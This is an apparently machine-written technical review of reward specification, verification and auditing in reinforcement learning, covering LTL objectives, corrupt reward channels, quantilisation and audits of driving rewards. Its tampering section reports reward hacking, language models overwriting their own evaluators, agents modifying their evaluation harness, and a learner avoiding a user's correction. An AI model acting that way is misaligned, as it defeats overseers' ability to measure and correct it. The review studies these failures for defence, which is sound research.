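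Abel and colleagues also provide a linear program that takes an environment and a list of acceptable policies and, in polynomial time, either constructs a suitable reward or shows that none exists. In trials on environments with a handful of states, nearly every setting had some randomly chosen tasks with no suitable reward. The test needs exact transition probabilities and an explicit list of policies, which limits its use in practice. The number of deterministic policies grows from 81 with four states and three actions to about $10^{60}$ with 100 states and four actions. Abel and colleagues also prove that a task can have a suitable reward in each of two environments but no single reward that suits both.

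### Why discounting cannot express "never"

Even the boat's reward machine fails when outcomes are random. Suppose the short route now passes beside the zone, and a current pushes the boat in 10 per cent of the time. The short route then earns an average of 90 per cent of 59.9, or about 53.9, which is more than the safe route's 48.8. The short route has the higher expected reward whenever the risk is below about 18.5 per cent, whereas the LTL formula ranks the safe route higher at any risk. A fixed penalty for entering the zone has the same weakness. If the risk is 1 per cent and the boat may still dock for 100 after entering, the penalty must exceed about 1,435 for the safe route to score higher.

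Alur, Bansal and colleagues (2021) prove in *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning* that no discounted reward machine can guarantee the highest possible chance of reaching a goal when transition probabilities are unknown, as they usually are in reinforcement learning. They describe a small environment with fixed states and actions where, for any such machine, some choice of probabilities makes the policy that maximizes reward fall short of that chance. The proof compares a route that is certain to reach the goal, but only after a very long delay, with a quick one that occasionally fails. Discounting shrinks the late reward almost to nothing, so the policy that maximizes reward takes the quick route. The argument covers rewards with unlimited memory, and a small change extends it to safety rules.

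Replacing the discounted sum with the long-run average reward fixes this for "reach" and "avoid". For example, a machine that gives a reward of 1 at every step after docking has an average equal to the probability of docking. Using the average doesn't fix the problem for "visit the dock again and again, forever". For any machine that reads only events, Alur and colleagues construct an environment in which a boat that is certain to keep returning, but only rarely, gets a lower average reward than a boat that returns often but has a small chance of failing permanently. They left open whether a machine built for the environment's particular states and actions could succeed. *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives via Optimality-Preserving Translation* (2024) gives a translation of LTL into average rewards that preserves the best policies.

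Published translations can contain errors too. *Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable* (2023) reports that a 2014 proposal, the first to turn LTL into rewards for learning without a model of the environment, was not entirely correct. Other researchers showed this with counterexamples five years later.

### Why LTL objectives are hard to learn

Training on the LTL formula directly avoids the translation but loses the usual guarantee that the learner will very probably have a nearly optimal policy after a number of samples that depends on the size of the environment and the accuracy required. Yang and colleagues prove that an LTL formula allows this guarantee in every environment only if a fixed number of steps is always enough to decide whether a trajectory satisfies the formula. Neither "eventually" nor "always" meets this condition. Alur and colleagues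 independently prove a similar result for safety and reachability.

The obstacle is a rare event. Imagine two environments in which a boat sits at a fork with two actions. Under one action it reaches the dock with probability $p$ at each attempt, and under the other it falls into a trap with the same probability. Otherwise it stays where it is. The two environments differ only in which action is which. Until the learner sees one of these rare moves it can only guess, and to be wrong with probability at most $\delta$ it needs at least

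$$N \ge \frac{\log(2\delta)}{\log(1-p)}$$

samples. For $\delta = 0.05$, that is about 2,300 samples when $p$ is one in a thousand and 2.3 million when it is one in a million. A learner that does not know $p$ can never tell whether it has enough. Yang and colleagues ran several published algorithms on this example and found that they did need more samples as $p$ fell.

Discounted rewards do come with such guarantees, because events far in the future hardly affect the return. For the same reason, they cannot express "never". For many real tasks, a time limit is a reasonable solution. "Dock within 200 steps and stay out of the zone until then" can be checked within 200 steps, so a learner can have the guarantee, and the limit matters little for a boat with a finite battery. Knowing the smallest transition probability in advance also restores the guarantee.

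### Verifying the reward code of a simulated racing car

*MOVEMO* (Mallozzi, Pardo and colleagues, Chalmers University of Technology, 2018) is the clearest attempt to verify a hand-written reward function before training. It modelled the reward for a simulated racing car as a network of automata, one for each goal, such as staying in the middle of the road or holding 100 km/h. The automata were checked with UPPAAL, a model checker that explores every reachable state of a model and returns a counterexample if a property fails. A second tool turned the verified automata into a program that computed the rewards during training.

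The verified model had six automata with 21 states in total. To keep the search finite, the team limited each sensor signal to a range and divided it into steps. They report that the checks helped them find and fix mistakes, but do not say how many.

The paper prints two of the properties, and both show how a specification can go wrong. In words, the first requires a negative speed reward when the car deviates from its target speed by more than 10 km/h. Its formula tests only whether the target speed minus the actual speed exceeds 10, so it covers a car that is too slow but not one that is too fast. The second requires a positive total reward when, among other things, the speed error is below 10 and the target speed minus the actual speed is above 10. If the speed error is that same difference, no state meets both conditions, and the property holds whatever the total reward is. These may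 be misprints, but a model checker would accept both formulas.

Verification also did not ensure good driving. The team compared the verified reward with a simpler published formula. On an empty track, the car trained with the verified reward learned faster and was stuck 4.6 per cent of the time, against 5.3 per cent with the simpler formula. With opponents on the track, it was stuck 37.2 per cent of the time, against 29.7 per cent. The two formulas reward different things, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of verification, but it shows that a car trained with a verified reward can still get stuck more often than one trained with a simpler formula.

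### Checking trained policies

Tools that examine a trained policy usually look for counterexamples, which are starting states from which the policy reaches an unsafe state. Boetius and Leue (2024), in *Counterexample-Guided Repair of Reinforcement Learning Systems Using Safety Critics*, distinguish falsifiers from verifiers. Both report only genuine counterexamples, but a verifier is also certain to find one if the policy is unsafe. Finding none therefore shows that the policy is safe within the model only if the tool is a verifier. The paper proposes alternating this search with retraining, a loop that may never end, and reports no experiments.

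In *Verification and Interpretation-Driven Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning Framework*, Yang, Zheng and Chen (2024) built such a loop, called Reintrainer, and tested it on six classic control tasks. It uses existing neural network verifiers to prove properties of the form "for every input in this range, the output stays in that range" over a limited number of steps. For the boat, such a property might be that the controller never steers towards the zone when within 2 metres of it. If a proof fails, Reintrainer measures how far the policy is from satisfying the property and adjusts the reward for the next round. An auditor would then have to examine the adjusted reward as well as the engineers' original formula.

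Sanano and colleagues argue that such proofs do not scale to the large networks common in robotics, so they check recorded runs instead. They trained a controller to drive a single track in the game *Mario Kart*, without opponents, and tested 100 runs against three rules. In the first test, 86 runs finished the lap in time, but only 30 kept to the speed limit and only 8 obeyed the rule about returning to the track. They then added a penalty for speeding, increased the penalty for long periods off the track, and relaxed the penalty for slow laps, which had encouraged speeding. After retraining, all 100 runs finished in time, 83 kept to the speed limit and 99 obeyed the rule about returning to the track.

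These are test results, not proofs, and even 100 successes in 100 runs are compatible, at 95 per cent confidence, with a failure rate of up to 3 per cent. The robustness scores were also less informative than they could have been. For the track rule, Sanano and colleagues report totals of −1,740 before retraining and 80 after, which are exactly the totals that would result if every passing run scored 1 and every failing run scored −19. Scores assigned this way cannot distinguish a brief excursion from a long one.

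### What a proof leaves out

The main objection to formal verification is that a proof covers only the model and the specification. The racing-car formulas could be wrong in ways the model checker could not detect, and a proof about the boat assumes that the chart, the currents and the position sensor match the model. If the zone on the chart is out of date, a verified boat can still sail through the current zone.

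Defenders of verification reply that it forces engineers to write these assumptions down, so others can check them one at a time. Alur and colleagues point out that a logical specification lets someone test a policy independently of the reward that trained it. A counterexample is also useful when the model is imperfect, because engineers can replay it on the real system. Mallozzi and colleagues acknowledge a gap between their model and the running code, and narrow it by generating the code from the model.

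The reply is convincing for errors in translation and for physical assumptions that a monitor can compare with sensor readings during use, but it is weaker for omissions. If a specification lacks a rule, a monitor generated from it will lack that rule too, and neither model checking nor a larger proof will supply it. People who know the task have to supply the missing rules, for instance through a hazard analysis. A limit on total cost during training avoids choosing a penalty by hand, but it also depends on someone having listed the right unsafe events.

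## Theory of faulty reward signals and tampering

A reward function can match its specification and still produce the wrong reward because a sensor fails, the surrounding software has a bug, or the trained system interferes with the signal. Reading the formula does not reveal these faults. Their effect depends largely on whether they occur at random or always in the same states.

### Random noise and systematic errors

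Random errors in the reward average out if they are unbiased, meaning that the average observed reward in each state equals the true reward. If the true reward is 1 and the noise has a standard deviation of 5, the average over 10,000 visits to a state is typically off by 0.05. *Corruption-Tolerant Asynchronous Q-Learning with Near-Optimal Rates* (2025) and *Robust Asynchronous Q-Learning under Reward and State Corruption via Batching* (2026) study a harsher case, in which the learner receives a false reward with a fixed probability at each step. If most rewards in every state are genuine, a robust average can still discount the false ones. But if a fault corrupts every reward in a particular state, further visits only make the wrong average more precise. If the fault also makes the reward too high, training steers the system towards that state.

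Unbiased sensor noise can cause a systematic error in the reward computed from the readings. The insulin reward from the first section gives +1 for a reading between 70 and 180 mg/dL and −10 for a reading below 70. If the monitor reads 10 mg/dL too high or too low with equal probability, a true level of 75 shows as 85 or 65, and the reward averages −4.5 instead of 1. A true level of 65 shows as 75 or 55, and the reward averages −4.5 instead of −10. The average reward therefore no longer distinguishes the safe level from the low one.

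Recent work on language models compares random and systematic errors in checkers, the programs that mark a model's answers right or wrong during training. If a checker accepts a fraction $a$ of wrong answers and rejects a fraction $b$ of right ones at random, wrong answers earn $a$ on average and right ones $1-b$. The gap shrinks from 1 to $1-a-b$, but right answers still earn more as long as it is positive. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, review 58 studies and conclude that random errors mostly slow learning. When Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, randomly reversed the test results for 20 per cent of the groups of programs a model wrote, its final score stayed within 1 percentage point of the score from clean training, although the margin of error allowed a loss of up to 2.9 points. However, Gupta and Joshi cite a model that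 collapsed with 30 per cent of rewards reversed, even though the gap was still 0.4.

Plesner and colleagues redrew the errors each time a problem came up, so their result does not cover a checker that makes the same mistake every time. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) built such mistakes into a checker for decimal arithmetic. When the checker accepted any answer containing the word "python", the model learned to write Python-like code followed by an invented result. Gupta and Joshi report that it got 0.6 per cent of problems right, against 85.6 per cent with an accurate checker. When the word was "Certainly", the model mostly still showed its working and added the word at the start, and its score levelled off at 64.3 per cent. The checker's error rate at the start of training did not predict how much the model's score suffered.

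Experimenters planted those errors, whereas *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) studies persistent errors that were already in a test suite in use. The effects of such errors can be milder. Gupta and Joshi list a case in which leaky unit tests inflated the training reward but did not affect accuracy on new problems.

### The corrupt reward model

Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, give the standard formal model of systematic errors. Each state $s$ has a true reward $\dot R(s)$ between 0 and 1, and a corruption function $C_s$ turns it into the reward that the learner observes:

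$$\hat R(s) = C_s\big(\dot R(s)\big)$$

In a state without a fault, $C_s$ leaves the reward unchanged. The main example is a boat-racing game on which Amodei and Clark trained a system in 2016. The boat circled in a small lagoon, repeatedly hit the same targets, and scored highly while losing every race. In the model, the true reward in the lagoon is 0 and the observed reward is high.

This can happen even when the boat's sensors and software work correctly. In the model, a badly chosen formula, a broken sensor and a hijacked signal count as the same problem, because each makes the delivered reward differ from the intended one. A small difference in score can be enough to make an agent abandon the intended task. The boat gave up the race for a circling strategy that scored only about 20 per cent more than a winning one.

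Regret measures the loss. If $\dot G_t(\mu,\pi)$ is the expected total true reward of policy $\pi$ over $t$ steps in world $\mu$, its regret is

$$\mathrm{Reg}(\mu,\pi,t) = \max_{\pi'} \dot G_t(\mu,\pi') - \dot G_t(\mu,\pi)$$

The worst-case regret is the largest value of this across all the worlds the learner might be in.

### Why more training data cannot expose the fault

Everitt and colleagues prove a no-free-lunch theorem for the case where nothing is known about the fault, so that every true reward and every corruption function is possible. The theorem states that any policy's worst-case regret is at least half the maximum worst-case regret.

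The proof pairs each world with a mirror image, in which every true reward $r$ becomes $1-r$ and the corruption function changes so that the observed rewards stay the same. In the mirror image of the boat game, the designers want the boat to circle and don't care about the race, but the scores are identical. A policy therefore behaves the same way in both worlds, and over 100 steps its true rewards in the two worlds add up to 100. If it earns 70 in one world, it earns 30 in the other. If the best policy in each world earns 100, the two regrets are 30 and 70. The regrets add up to 100 for any policy, so the larger one is always at least 50.

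Engineers usually know something about the likely faults, so assuming total ignorance is extreme. Everitt and colleagues therefore assume that some states are certainly safe from corruption and that at most $q$ of the remaining risky states are corrupt. They also assume an easy environment, where the learner can reach any state and stay there, and where many states have high true rewards.

Even this is not enough for two idealised learners. One maximises the observed reward. The other, a more cautious Bayesian, uses observed rewards to update the probability of each possible world and maximises the expected true reward. With $n$ risky states, both can have a long-run regret of $1 - 1/n$ per step, even if only two of those states are corrupt. For 100 risky states, that is 0.99 out of a maximum of 1.

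The cautious learner fails because it visits every state and then settles in the one that looks best, while another world produces exactly the same observations but gives that state the lowest true reward and the state that looked worst the highest. Only those two states are corrupt, so this world is within the limits. The theorem concerns the worst world in the set. The same learner may do well in most others, but it cannot tell from its observations which world it is in.

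### Feedback from other states

An ordinary learner observes a state's reward only while it is in that state, so if the state is corrupt, the learner has no other evidence about its reward. Everitt and colleagues propose decoupled feedback, which lets the learner receive information about one state's reward while in another. For example, a supervisor in a laboratory might rate a recording of what a robot did elsewhere.

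Suppose there are two states, each with a reward of 0 or 1, and at most one of them corrupts the reports received there. If the reports received in each state give 0 for the first state and 1 for the second, they must be right, because an error would require both states to be corrupt. An ordinary learner receives only a report of the current state's reward, so it would see 0 in the first state and 1 in the second, which is also consistent with true rewards of 0 and 0, or 1 and 1.

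The learner can work out every true reward if it can observe each state either from a safe state or from more than $2q$ states, which is enough to guarantee that a majority vote is right. Its average regret can then fall to zero. Everitt and colleagues think that careful human ratings and stories about many situations could each meet these conditions. Inferring a person's goals from their actions often could not, because each action mainly gives information about nearby states.

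The result assumes that corruption depends on where the learner is when it receives a report, not on which state the report describes. This assumption fits a sensor that fails in the shower, but not the boat, because the boat's reward code overvalues the lagoon wherever someone runs it, even at the finish line.

### Quantilisation

When no outside feedback is available, another option is to optimise less hard. A quantiliser chooses at random among the states whose observed reward is above a threshold, instead of always taking the highest. If at most $q$ of the $|S|$ states are corrupt and the environment is easy in the sense above, the best threshold is $1-\sqrt{q/|S|}$, and the long-run regret per step is at most

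$$1 - \left(1 - \sqrt{q/|S|}\right)^2$$

With one corrupt state in 1,000, the threshold is about 0.97. The assumptions guarantee that about 32 states pass it, so the chance of picking the corrupt one is about 3 per cent, and the regret is at most about 0.06. The protection comes from having many good options. For the boat, Everitt and colleagues suggest that giving up about 20 per cent of the score would allow many winning strategies. But their bound weakens when a learner cannot stay in one rewarding state, and they describe the general version as unsuitable for practical use.

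They tested the simple version on a grid of 25 tiles. One corrupt tile showed a reward of 1 but was worth 0, each goal tile was worth 0.9, and empty tiles were worth 0.1. The table gives the average true reward over 100 runs for Q-learning, a standard algorithm, and for quantilisers at three different thresholds. The last column gives the true reward expected from choosing uniformly among the tiles that pass the threshold.

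| Goal tiles | Q-learning | Threshold 0.2 | Threshold 0.5 | Threshold 0.8 | Even choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.009 | 0.378 | 0.133 | 0.049 | 0.45 |
| 2 | 0.031 | 0.594 | 0.621 | 0.504 | 0.60 |
| 4 | 0.009 | 0.738 | 0.666 | 0.765 | 0.72 |

Q-learning spent almost all its time on the corrupt tile. The quantilisers did far better with two or four goals, though individual runs varied widely because an unlucky draw still led to the corrupt tile. With one goal, the same two tiles pass all three thresholds, so the threshold should make no difference, yet the true reward falls from 0.378 to 0.049 as the threshold rises. The paper does not explain this, so the experiment supports the theory less well when good options are scarce.

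### Two kinds of tampering

The corrupt reward model includes cases where the system itself causes the fault. Reinforcement learning theory normally places the reward mechanism outside the environment, where no action can affect it. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) points out that, for a general-purpose system, the computer storing the reward is part of the environment.

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two ways a system can tamper with its reward. It can change the reward function, for instance by editing its code or interfering with the feedback that updates it. It can also feed the function false inputs, as a self-driving car would if it used a GPS bug to appear to be at its destination. The boat did neither, since it only collected points that the reward function already awarded.

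Their causal influence diagrams show the difference. Each node is a variable, and an arrow means that one variable can affect another. With $A$ for an action, $S$ for the state of the world, $O$ for an observation and $R$ for the reward, the main paths are:

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{intended:}\quad & A_1 \to S_2 \to R_2\\
\text{function tampering:}\quad & A_1 \to \Theta^R_2 \to R_2\\
\text{input tampering:}\quad & A_1 \to \Theta^O_2 \to O_2 \to R_2
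\end{aligned}$$

Here $\Theta^R$ stands for the settings of the reward function and $\Theta^O$ for the relation between the world and what the sensors show. An agent can have an incentive to tamper with a variable to raise its reward only if a path runs from an action through that variable to the reward, but such a path does not prove that the incentive exists.

A small grid game illustrates both kinds of tampering. The user wants diamonds in a goal area and no rocks, but the reward function starts with the wrong settings and rewards rocks. The agent can correct the settings by visiting the user, or reverse them by stepping on two special tiles. A standard learner sets both diamonds and rocks to give reward and collects everything. In another version, the learner can in effect tape pictures of diamonds to its own camera, so the reward code, though correct, counts diamonds that are not there.

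One proposed defence against function tampering is to judge every future outcome by the current reward function, so that changing the function later brings no gain. If the learner considers how a new function would change its later behaviour, it has a reason to protect the current one, and in the game it avoids the user and keeps collecting rocks. If it ignores that effect when planning, it neither avoids correction nor touches the tiles. This holds only if the reward function cannot influence the world and the reward depends only on the state.

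Another defence is to have the learner treat the user's corrections as evidence about the intended reward, or predict which reward function the user would have supplied if the learner had followed a fixed, safe policy. The learner can then plan for corrections, but it may ignore a valid one if the designers misjudged how users give corrections.

Designers can guard against input tampering by making the reward depend on either the whole history of actions and observations or the learner's own estimate of the state of the world. A history-based reward that prevents tampering exists whenever some fixed policy reliably does the task. However, the simplest one rewards only following that policy, and anyone who could write it could program the policy directly. The estimate-based version works only if observations sometimes reveal real progress and the reward function interprets the estimate correctly.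 Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that none of these designs solves the problem of writing a good reward function.

*Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski, 2026) turns the idea of judging changes by current values into a working algorithm. When a new experience brings an unexpected reward, the algorithm trains two copies of the system, one with that experience and one without. It scores both copies by the system's current estimates and discards the experience if learning from it lowers the score. In four grid games and three simulated robot tasks with false bonuses, including simulated sensor failures, the algorithm performed about as well as a learner trained on the true reward.

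The algorithm needs starting data free of reward hacking, and much of the protection may come from those data. In five of the seven tasks, a learner trained on a frozen reward model fitted to those data matched the one trained on the true reward. In a game where a bucket makes every tomato look watered, the algorithm worked only when the researchers gave it a model that tracked the real tomatoes. Opryshko and colleagues also say that the algorithm would not catch the circling boat if it had already learned to value the points.

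Tampering also occurs when language models can edit the programs that test them. In one experiment in Gupta and Joshi's review, a small model that could overwrite its evaluator ended up doing so in 99.9 per cent of attempts and solving 1.2 per cent of the problems. In another, models learned to tamper in only two of eight runs that used reinforcement learning alone, so write access does not always lead to tampering.

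### Independent checks in an audit

These results mean an auditor needs some measurements from outside the reward channel. For an insulin pump, laboratory blood tests could serve as the safe states. Extra sensors help only if they fail independently. A second monitor of the same model also cannot read below 40 mg/dL, so it would give the same reading as the first when the patient's glucose is 25. If three sensors share a fault, a majority vote needs at least seven sensors in total to overrule them. To catch a fault in the reward formula, the check has to measure the outcome itself, such as the boat's finishing position.

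The choice of which states to check also matters. If one of 1,000 states is corrupt, checking 100 at random has a 10 per cent chance of including it, while a system trained on the faulty reward may spend nearly all its time in that state. The auditor should therefore check the states with the highest observed rewards first, even if they look like successes.

An auditor can look for routes to tampering by drawing a causal diagram of the actual system that includes every file, sensor and message between an action and the reward. Each variable that the system can alter needs either a barrier or an independent record, and the record must also cover changes over time. *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents* (2026) warns that when agents modify their own evaluation code, later versions can inherit the changes and build on them. It therefore audits changes to that code from one version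 to the next, whereas earlier benchmarks tested whether an agent cheats on a given task.

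## Audits of published driving rewards

Knox and colleagues audited the reward functions in 19 research papers on self-driving cars to find out how often published rewards go wrong. Theorems and invented examples can explain how such failures happen, but not how common they are. Without training any cars, they calculated by hand the returns of a few simple drives for nine of the papers. In seven of the nine, driving halfway and then crashing had a higher return than staying parked.

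### Choosing the papers

Thirteen of the 19 papers come from leading robotics and machine learning venues. They were all the papers on reinforcement learning for driving that the team had found there when the survey began. The other six come from respected venues that specialise in driving. The team then picked ten "focus papers", arbitrarily by their own account, and tried to determine each one's full reward function, discount factor, time step and rules for ending an episode.

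Only one of the ten papers described all four thoroughly, so Knox and colleagues had to get the missing details of the other nine from their authors. Such details can matter as much as the formula. A paper on highway driving gives up to 1 point per step for speed and subtracts 10 for a collision, but its first author did not know how much simulated time a step covered. The team assumed about 30 steps a second, so the collision penalty cancels the reward from a third of a second of fast driving. At one step a second, it would cancel the reward from ten seconds.

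### The eight checks

The audit consists of eight sanity checks:

| Check | What the auditor looks for | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe shaping | Reward for a way of driving instead of an outcome, with no good argument that it is harmless | Define it separately from the true reward, use a safe method or remove it |
| Preference order | Two trajectories that people rank one way and the reward ranks the other | Change the reward to agree with people |
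| Risk tolerance | A crash rate that the reward accepts and people would not | Change the reward to match the risk people accept |
| Learnable loopholes | Bad behaviour in a trained system that raises its return | Stop rewarding the behaviour |
| Missing attributes | An outcome that matters to people but has no term in the reward | Add a term |
| Redundant attributes | Two terms that count the same outcome | Remove the overlap |
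| Trial-and-error design | Reward terms or weights adjusted until the trained system behaved well | Adjust only the shaping, or correct how the reward measures outcomes |
| Incomplete specification | A missing reward term, discount factor, time step or ending rule | Publish all of them, with reasons |

Redundant attributes, trial-and-error design and incomplete specification are only warnings that a reward needs a closer look. Failing any of the other checks means the reward has a flaw. The boundary is partly a matter of judgement, since Knox and colleagues originally classed missing attributes as a warning too, in their preprint.

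### Rewards for how to drive

The team were confident that 13 of the 19 papers used reward shaping, and thought another two arguably did. The shaped rewards encourage habits that usually go with good driving, such as staying near the centre of the lane, overtaking, steering straight and not changing lanes. But a penalty for changing lanes also discourages a car from moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving unpredictably.

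Knox and colleagues argue that a fuel-cost term differs from a reward for staying in the centre of the lane. The fuel term could also discourage a car from accelerating out of danger, but fuel is an outcome people care about. If the term is weighted correctly, people would accept the trade-off between fuel and safety, and the danger of a collision would far outweigh the fuel. Nobody values lane centring for its own sake, so a car that gains centring reward at the expense of safety has got worse.

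Of the 13 papers, eight were focus papers, and none of these eight separated the shaping from the true reward or offered a guarantee like that of the potential-based shaping theorem. Only two acknowledged using shaping, and only one of those, on a racing game, discussed the harm it caused. Its cars did not take the best line around the track, partly because the reward kept them in the middle.

### Crashing or staying parked

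To check preference order, the team compared two drives that almost anyone would rank the same way: one in which the car drives faultlessly to the halfway point and then crashes, and one in which it never moves. They left out one focus paper because collisions seemed impossible in its simulation. The table gives the undiscounted returns for the other nine, along with the return for a completed trip.

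| Task | Crash halfway | Parked | Completed trip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crossing an intersection | −10.1 | −1 | 0.8 |
| Driving among pedestrians | −2,342 | −120 | −31 |
| Roundabout | 602 | −50 | 1,225 |
| City driving, CARLA baseline | 501 | 0 | 1,003 |
| City driving with turn commands | 16,900 | 0 | 36,000 |
| City driving with a motion planner | 175 | −3,711 | 550 |
| City driving with target speeds | 599 | 25 | 1,200 |
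| Highway driving | 674 | 0 | 1,368 |
| Racing game | 532,980 | 0 | 1,065,960 |

Two of these figures correct slips in the audit's appendix. The appendix lists the return for the crash among pedestrians as −515.71, which is the return for hitting someone at zero speed, and repeats that figure in the formula for the indifference point. The final results, however, match the correct return of about −2,342. The appendix also appears to subtract the collision penalty from the return for the completed highway trip. Neither slip affects the results.

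Only the rewards for the intersection and for driving among pedestrians rank the parked car above the crash. The other seven reward the car continuously as it drives, so by the halfway point it has earned far more than the crash subtracts. In the reward with target speeds, for example, perfect driving earns 1 point every tenth of a second and a crash subtracts 1 point. Someone reading the formula would see that the penalty is as large as the best possible reward for a step, but could easily miss that the car collects 600 such rewards before the halfway point.

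All nine rewards still rank a completed trip above a crash, so a car that can finish safely has an incentive to do so. That incentive can be weak near the destination. The reward published with CARLA, a widely used driving simulator, gives 1 point per metre. A car that crashes 10 metres short of its destination gets 991 points, compared with 1,003 for arriving.

### How much risk a reward accepts

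Passing the crash-or-parked test does not make a reward safe, because it might still favour driving when the chance of a crash is far too high. Call the crash A, staying parked B and the completed trip C, and let $p$ be the probability of completing the trip. The reward is indifferent between driving and staying parked when

$$G(B) = p\,G(C) + (1-p)\,G(A)$$

which rearranges to

$$p = \frac{G(B)-G(A)}{G(C)-G(A)}$$

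At this point there are $p/(1-p)$ completed trips for every crash. Each crash also adds half a trip, because it happens at the halfway point. If a full trip has length $L$, the distance driven per crash is therefore

$$\left(\frac{p}{1-p} + \frac{1}{2}\right) L$$

Suppose a reward gives returns of 100 for a completed trip of 10 km, −200 for a crash and 0 for staying parked. Then $p$ is 2/3, which means two completed trips for each crash, or 25 km driven per crash. Although the crash penalty is twice the return for a completed trip, any car that crashes less often than once every 25 km scores higher than one that stays parked.

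Knox and colleagues estimated how far American drivers of different ages travel per police-reported collision. Their lowest benchmark was for 16- and 17-year-olds over the legal alcohol limit, estimated by assuming that alcohol raises crash risk by a factor of 37. None of the nine rewards requires safer driving than this. The strictest, for driving among pedestrians, has its indifference point at one crash every 1.02 km, about 2,000 times as often as the drunk teenagers crash. The intersection reward has its indifference point at one crash every 0.11 km. The other seven have none, because even a car that crashed on every trip would score higher than a parked one.

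The factor of 2,000 implies that the drunk teenager drives roughly 2,000 km per crash. To require the same distance per crash, the invented reward would need a return of about −20,000 for a crash instead of −200.

### Loopholes, omissions and tuning

To confirm a suspected loophole, an auditor takes a trajectory in which a trained car behaves badly, edits it just enough to remove the bad behaviour, and compares the two returns. If the original earns more, the reward probably encourages the bad behaviour. The team found no catastrophic loopholes in the driving papers. They suggest that designers had already noticed such behaviour and adjusted the reward to stop it. In a mild example that remained, racing cars kept to the middle of the track.

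To check for missing attributes, the team compared the ten focus rewards with its own list of what matters in driving, which includes obeying the law, fuel use, wear on the vehicle, passengers' experience and effects on people outside the car. Every reward lacked at least one item. This result is weaker than the calculations because it depends on the list and on what counts as covering an item. For instance, a penalty for acceleration partly covers both fuel use and passenger comfort.

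Adding a missing term is not always simple. The share of the route completed is an obvious measure of progress, but it gives the same score to a taxi that always drops its passenger halfway and one that completes half its trips and cancels the rest before they start. Most passengers would prefer the second. Knox and colleagues suggest expressing every outcome in money so that the terms can be added without arbitrary weights, though they had not tried this for driving. They note that the US Department of Transportation valued a statistical life at $11.6 million in 2020.

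Terms can also overlap. A reward that penalises both collisions and repair costs counts damage to the car twice. A designer could split the collision penalty into harm to people, damage to other property and damage to the car, then drop the last part. The audit does not report how many papers have this problem.

Researchers who described how they designed the rewards in eight papers had all adjusted the terms or weights by trial and error until the trained car drove well enough. Knox and colleagues object that a reward tuned this way may suit only one learning algorithm and one length of training. Designers probably train for longer once they have settled on a reward, and a comparison of algorithms will favour the one they used for tuning. Knox and colleagues knew of no research on the consequences, but later experiments with designers have examined them. They accept trial and error for shaping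 terms, and when a trained car's behaviour teaches the designers something about what they want.

### Do the results hold up?

The audit adds up rewards without discounting. Most of the papers trained with a discount factor of 0.99, though the paper on driving among pedestrians did not discount. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) points out that the reward and the discount factor together determine how trajectories rank, so leaving out the discount factor could change the result. With each paper's own discount factor and the audit's other assumptions, all seven rewards still rank the crash above staying parked, and the indifference point for the intersection moves only from 0.11 km to about 0.14 km.

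The reward in the paper on city driving with turn commands looks worse once we account for its discount factor of 0.9 per tenth of a second. At the start of the drive, a crash 30 seconds away has almost no effect on the return, so crashing halfway and completing the trip are both worth about 600.

The assumptions about the parked car matter more. In the pedestrian reward, a stationary car loses 1 point a second, and the audit stops counting at 120 seconds, although the original training did not treat running out of time as the end of an episode. If the car had to wait longer than about 39 minutes, the crash would score higher than waiting. If declining the trip carried no penalty, as the audit assumes for the highway, even a completed trip would score lower than staying parked.

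The result for the motion planner could reverse. The audit penalizes the parked car for falling short of a target speed of 60 km/h, but the system sets its own target. If it could lower the target almost to zero, staying parked would earn up to about 2,290 points, because the reward also gives points for distance from other vehicles. That is over four times the return for a completed trip. The reward would then pass the crash-or-parked test but fail a different one, because it would favor staying parked over completing the trip, which few people want.

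The comparison with human drivers is also rough. Police reports miss many minor collisions, while a simulator can count every contact. The intersection task is only about 20 metres long, so the audit treats all driving as crossing intersections. If a car met one intersection every 500 metres and was safe in between, the crash rate acceptable under the reward would be about one every 3 km. That is still hundreds of times the drunk-driver estimate, so the conclusion does not depend on a precise benchmark.

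One of the seven failing rewards comes from the racing game, where real-world safety standards do not apply, as Knox and colleagues acknowledge. Without it, six of eight rewards fail. The team thought a similar share of the rewards in the nine papers outside the focus group would fail, but did not calculate their returns.

Deciding which terms count as shaping also involves judgement, and the label can hide what a term does. The CARLA reward subtracts twice the change in how much of the car overlaps the sidewalk. The car loses up to 2 points for mounting the sidewalk and regains them when it leaves. Without discounting, these amounts cancel, as in potential-based shaping, so a car could drive along the sidewalk for most of its route and incur no net penalty, provided it left before the end. The audit lists the matching term for the opposite lane as shaping that could discourage good driving,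 but the more serious fault in the sidewalk term is that it barely discourages driving on the sidewalk.

The results cover reward formulas in research papers, most of which trained cars in simulators, and are weak evidence about the rewards used in commercial vehicles. Most of the focus papers that used reward shaping compared their cars by measures other than return, so a reader cannot tell whether a collision came from a faulty reward or from incomplete training.

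### The case against heavy crash penalties

The main objection to demanding human-level safety from a reward is that a car can learn not to move if the crash penalty is large. Early in training, a car might crash on one trip in ten. With the invented reward and a crash return of −200, driving still averages 70 points, which is better than 0 for staying parked. With a crash return of −20,000, driving averages −1,910, and the car has to complete about 199 trips in 200 before driving averages more than staying parked. It may learn to stay parked long before it gets that good.

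*DriveMind* (2025) reports this kind of behaviour in two reward designs it used for comparison. Cars trained with only a collision penalty ended up almost stationary, and a reward with large safety penalties often led to overcautious driving. The first case is weak support for the objection, because staying parked is one of the best policies under a reward with no term for progress. The second case fits the objection better, since that reward was meant to produce smooth driving.

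Knox and colleagues reply that designers can start from a policy that already drives reasonably well, or use shaping with care. They also argue that a lenient penalty solves the problem only for a beginner. The penalty that discourages crashes without stopping the car from driving gets larger as the car improves, but the true reward should not depend on how well the car currently drives. They propose setting the true penalty at the level people want, but starting training with a much smaller one and gradually raising it to that level. The smaller penalty is temporary shaping, and by the end the car is training on the true reward.

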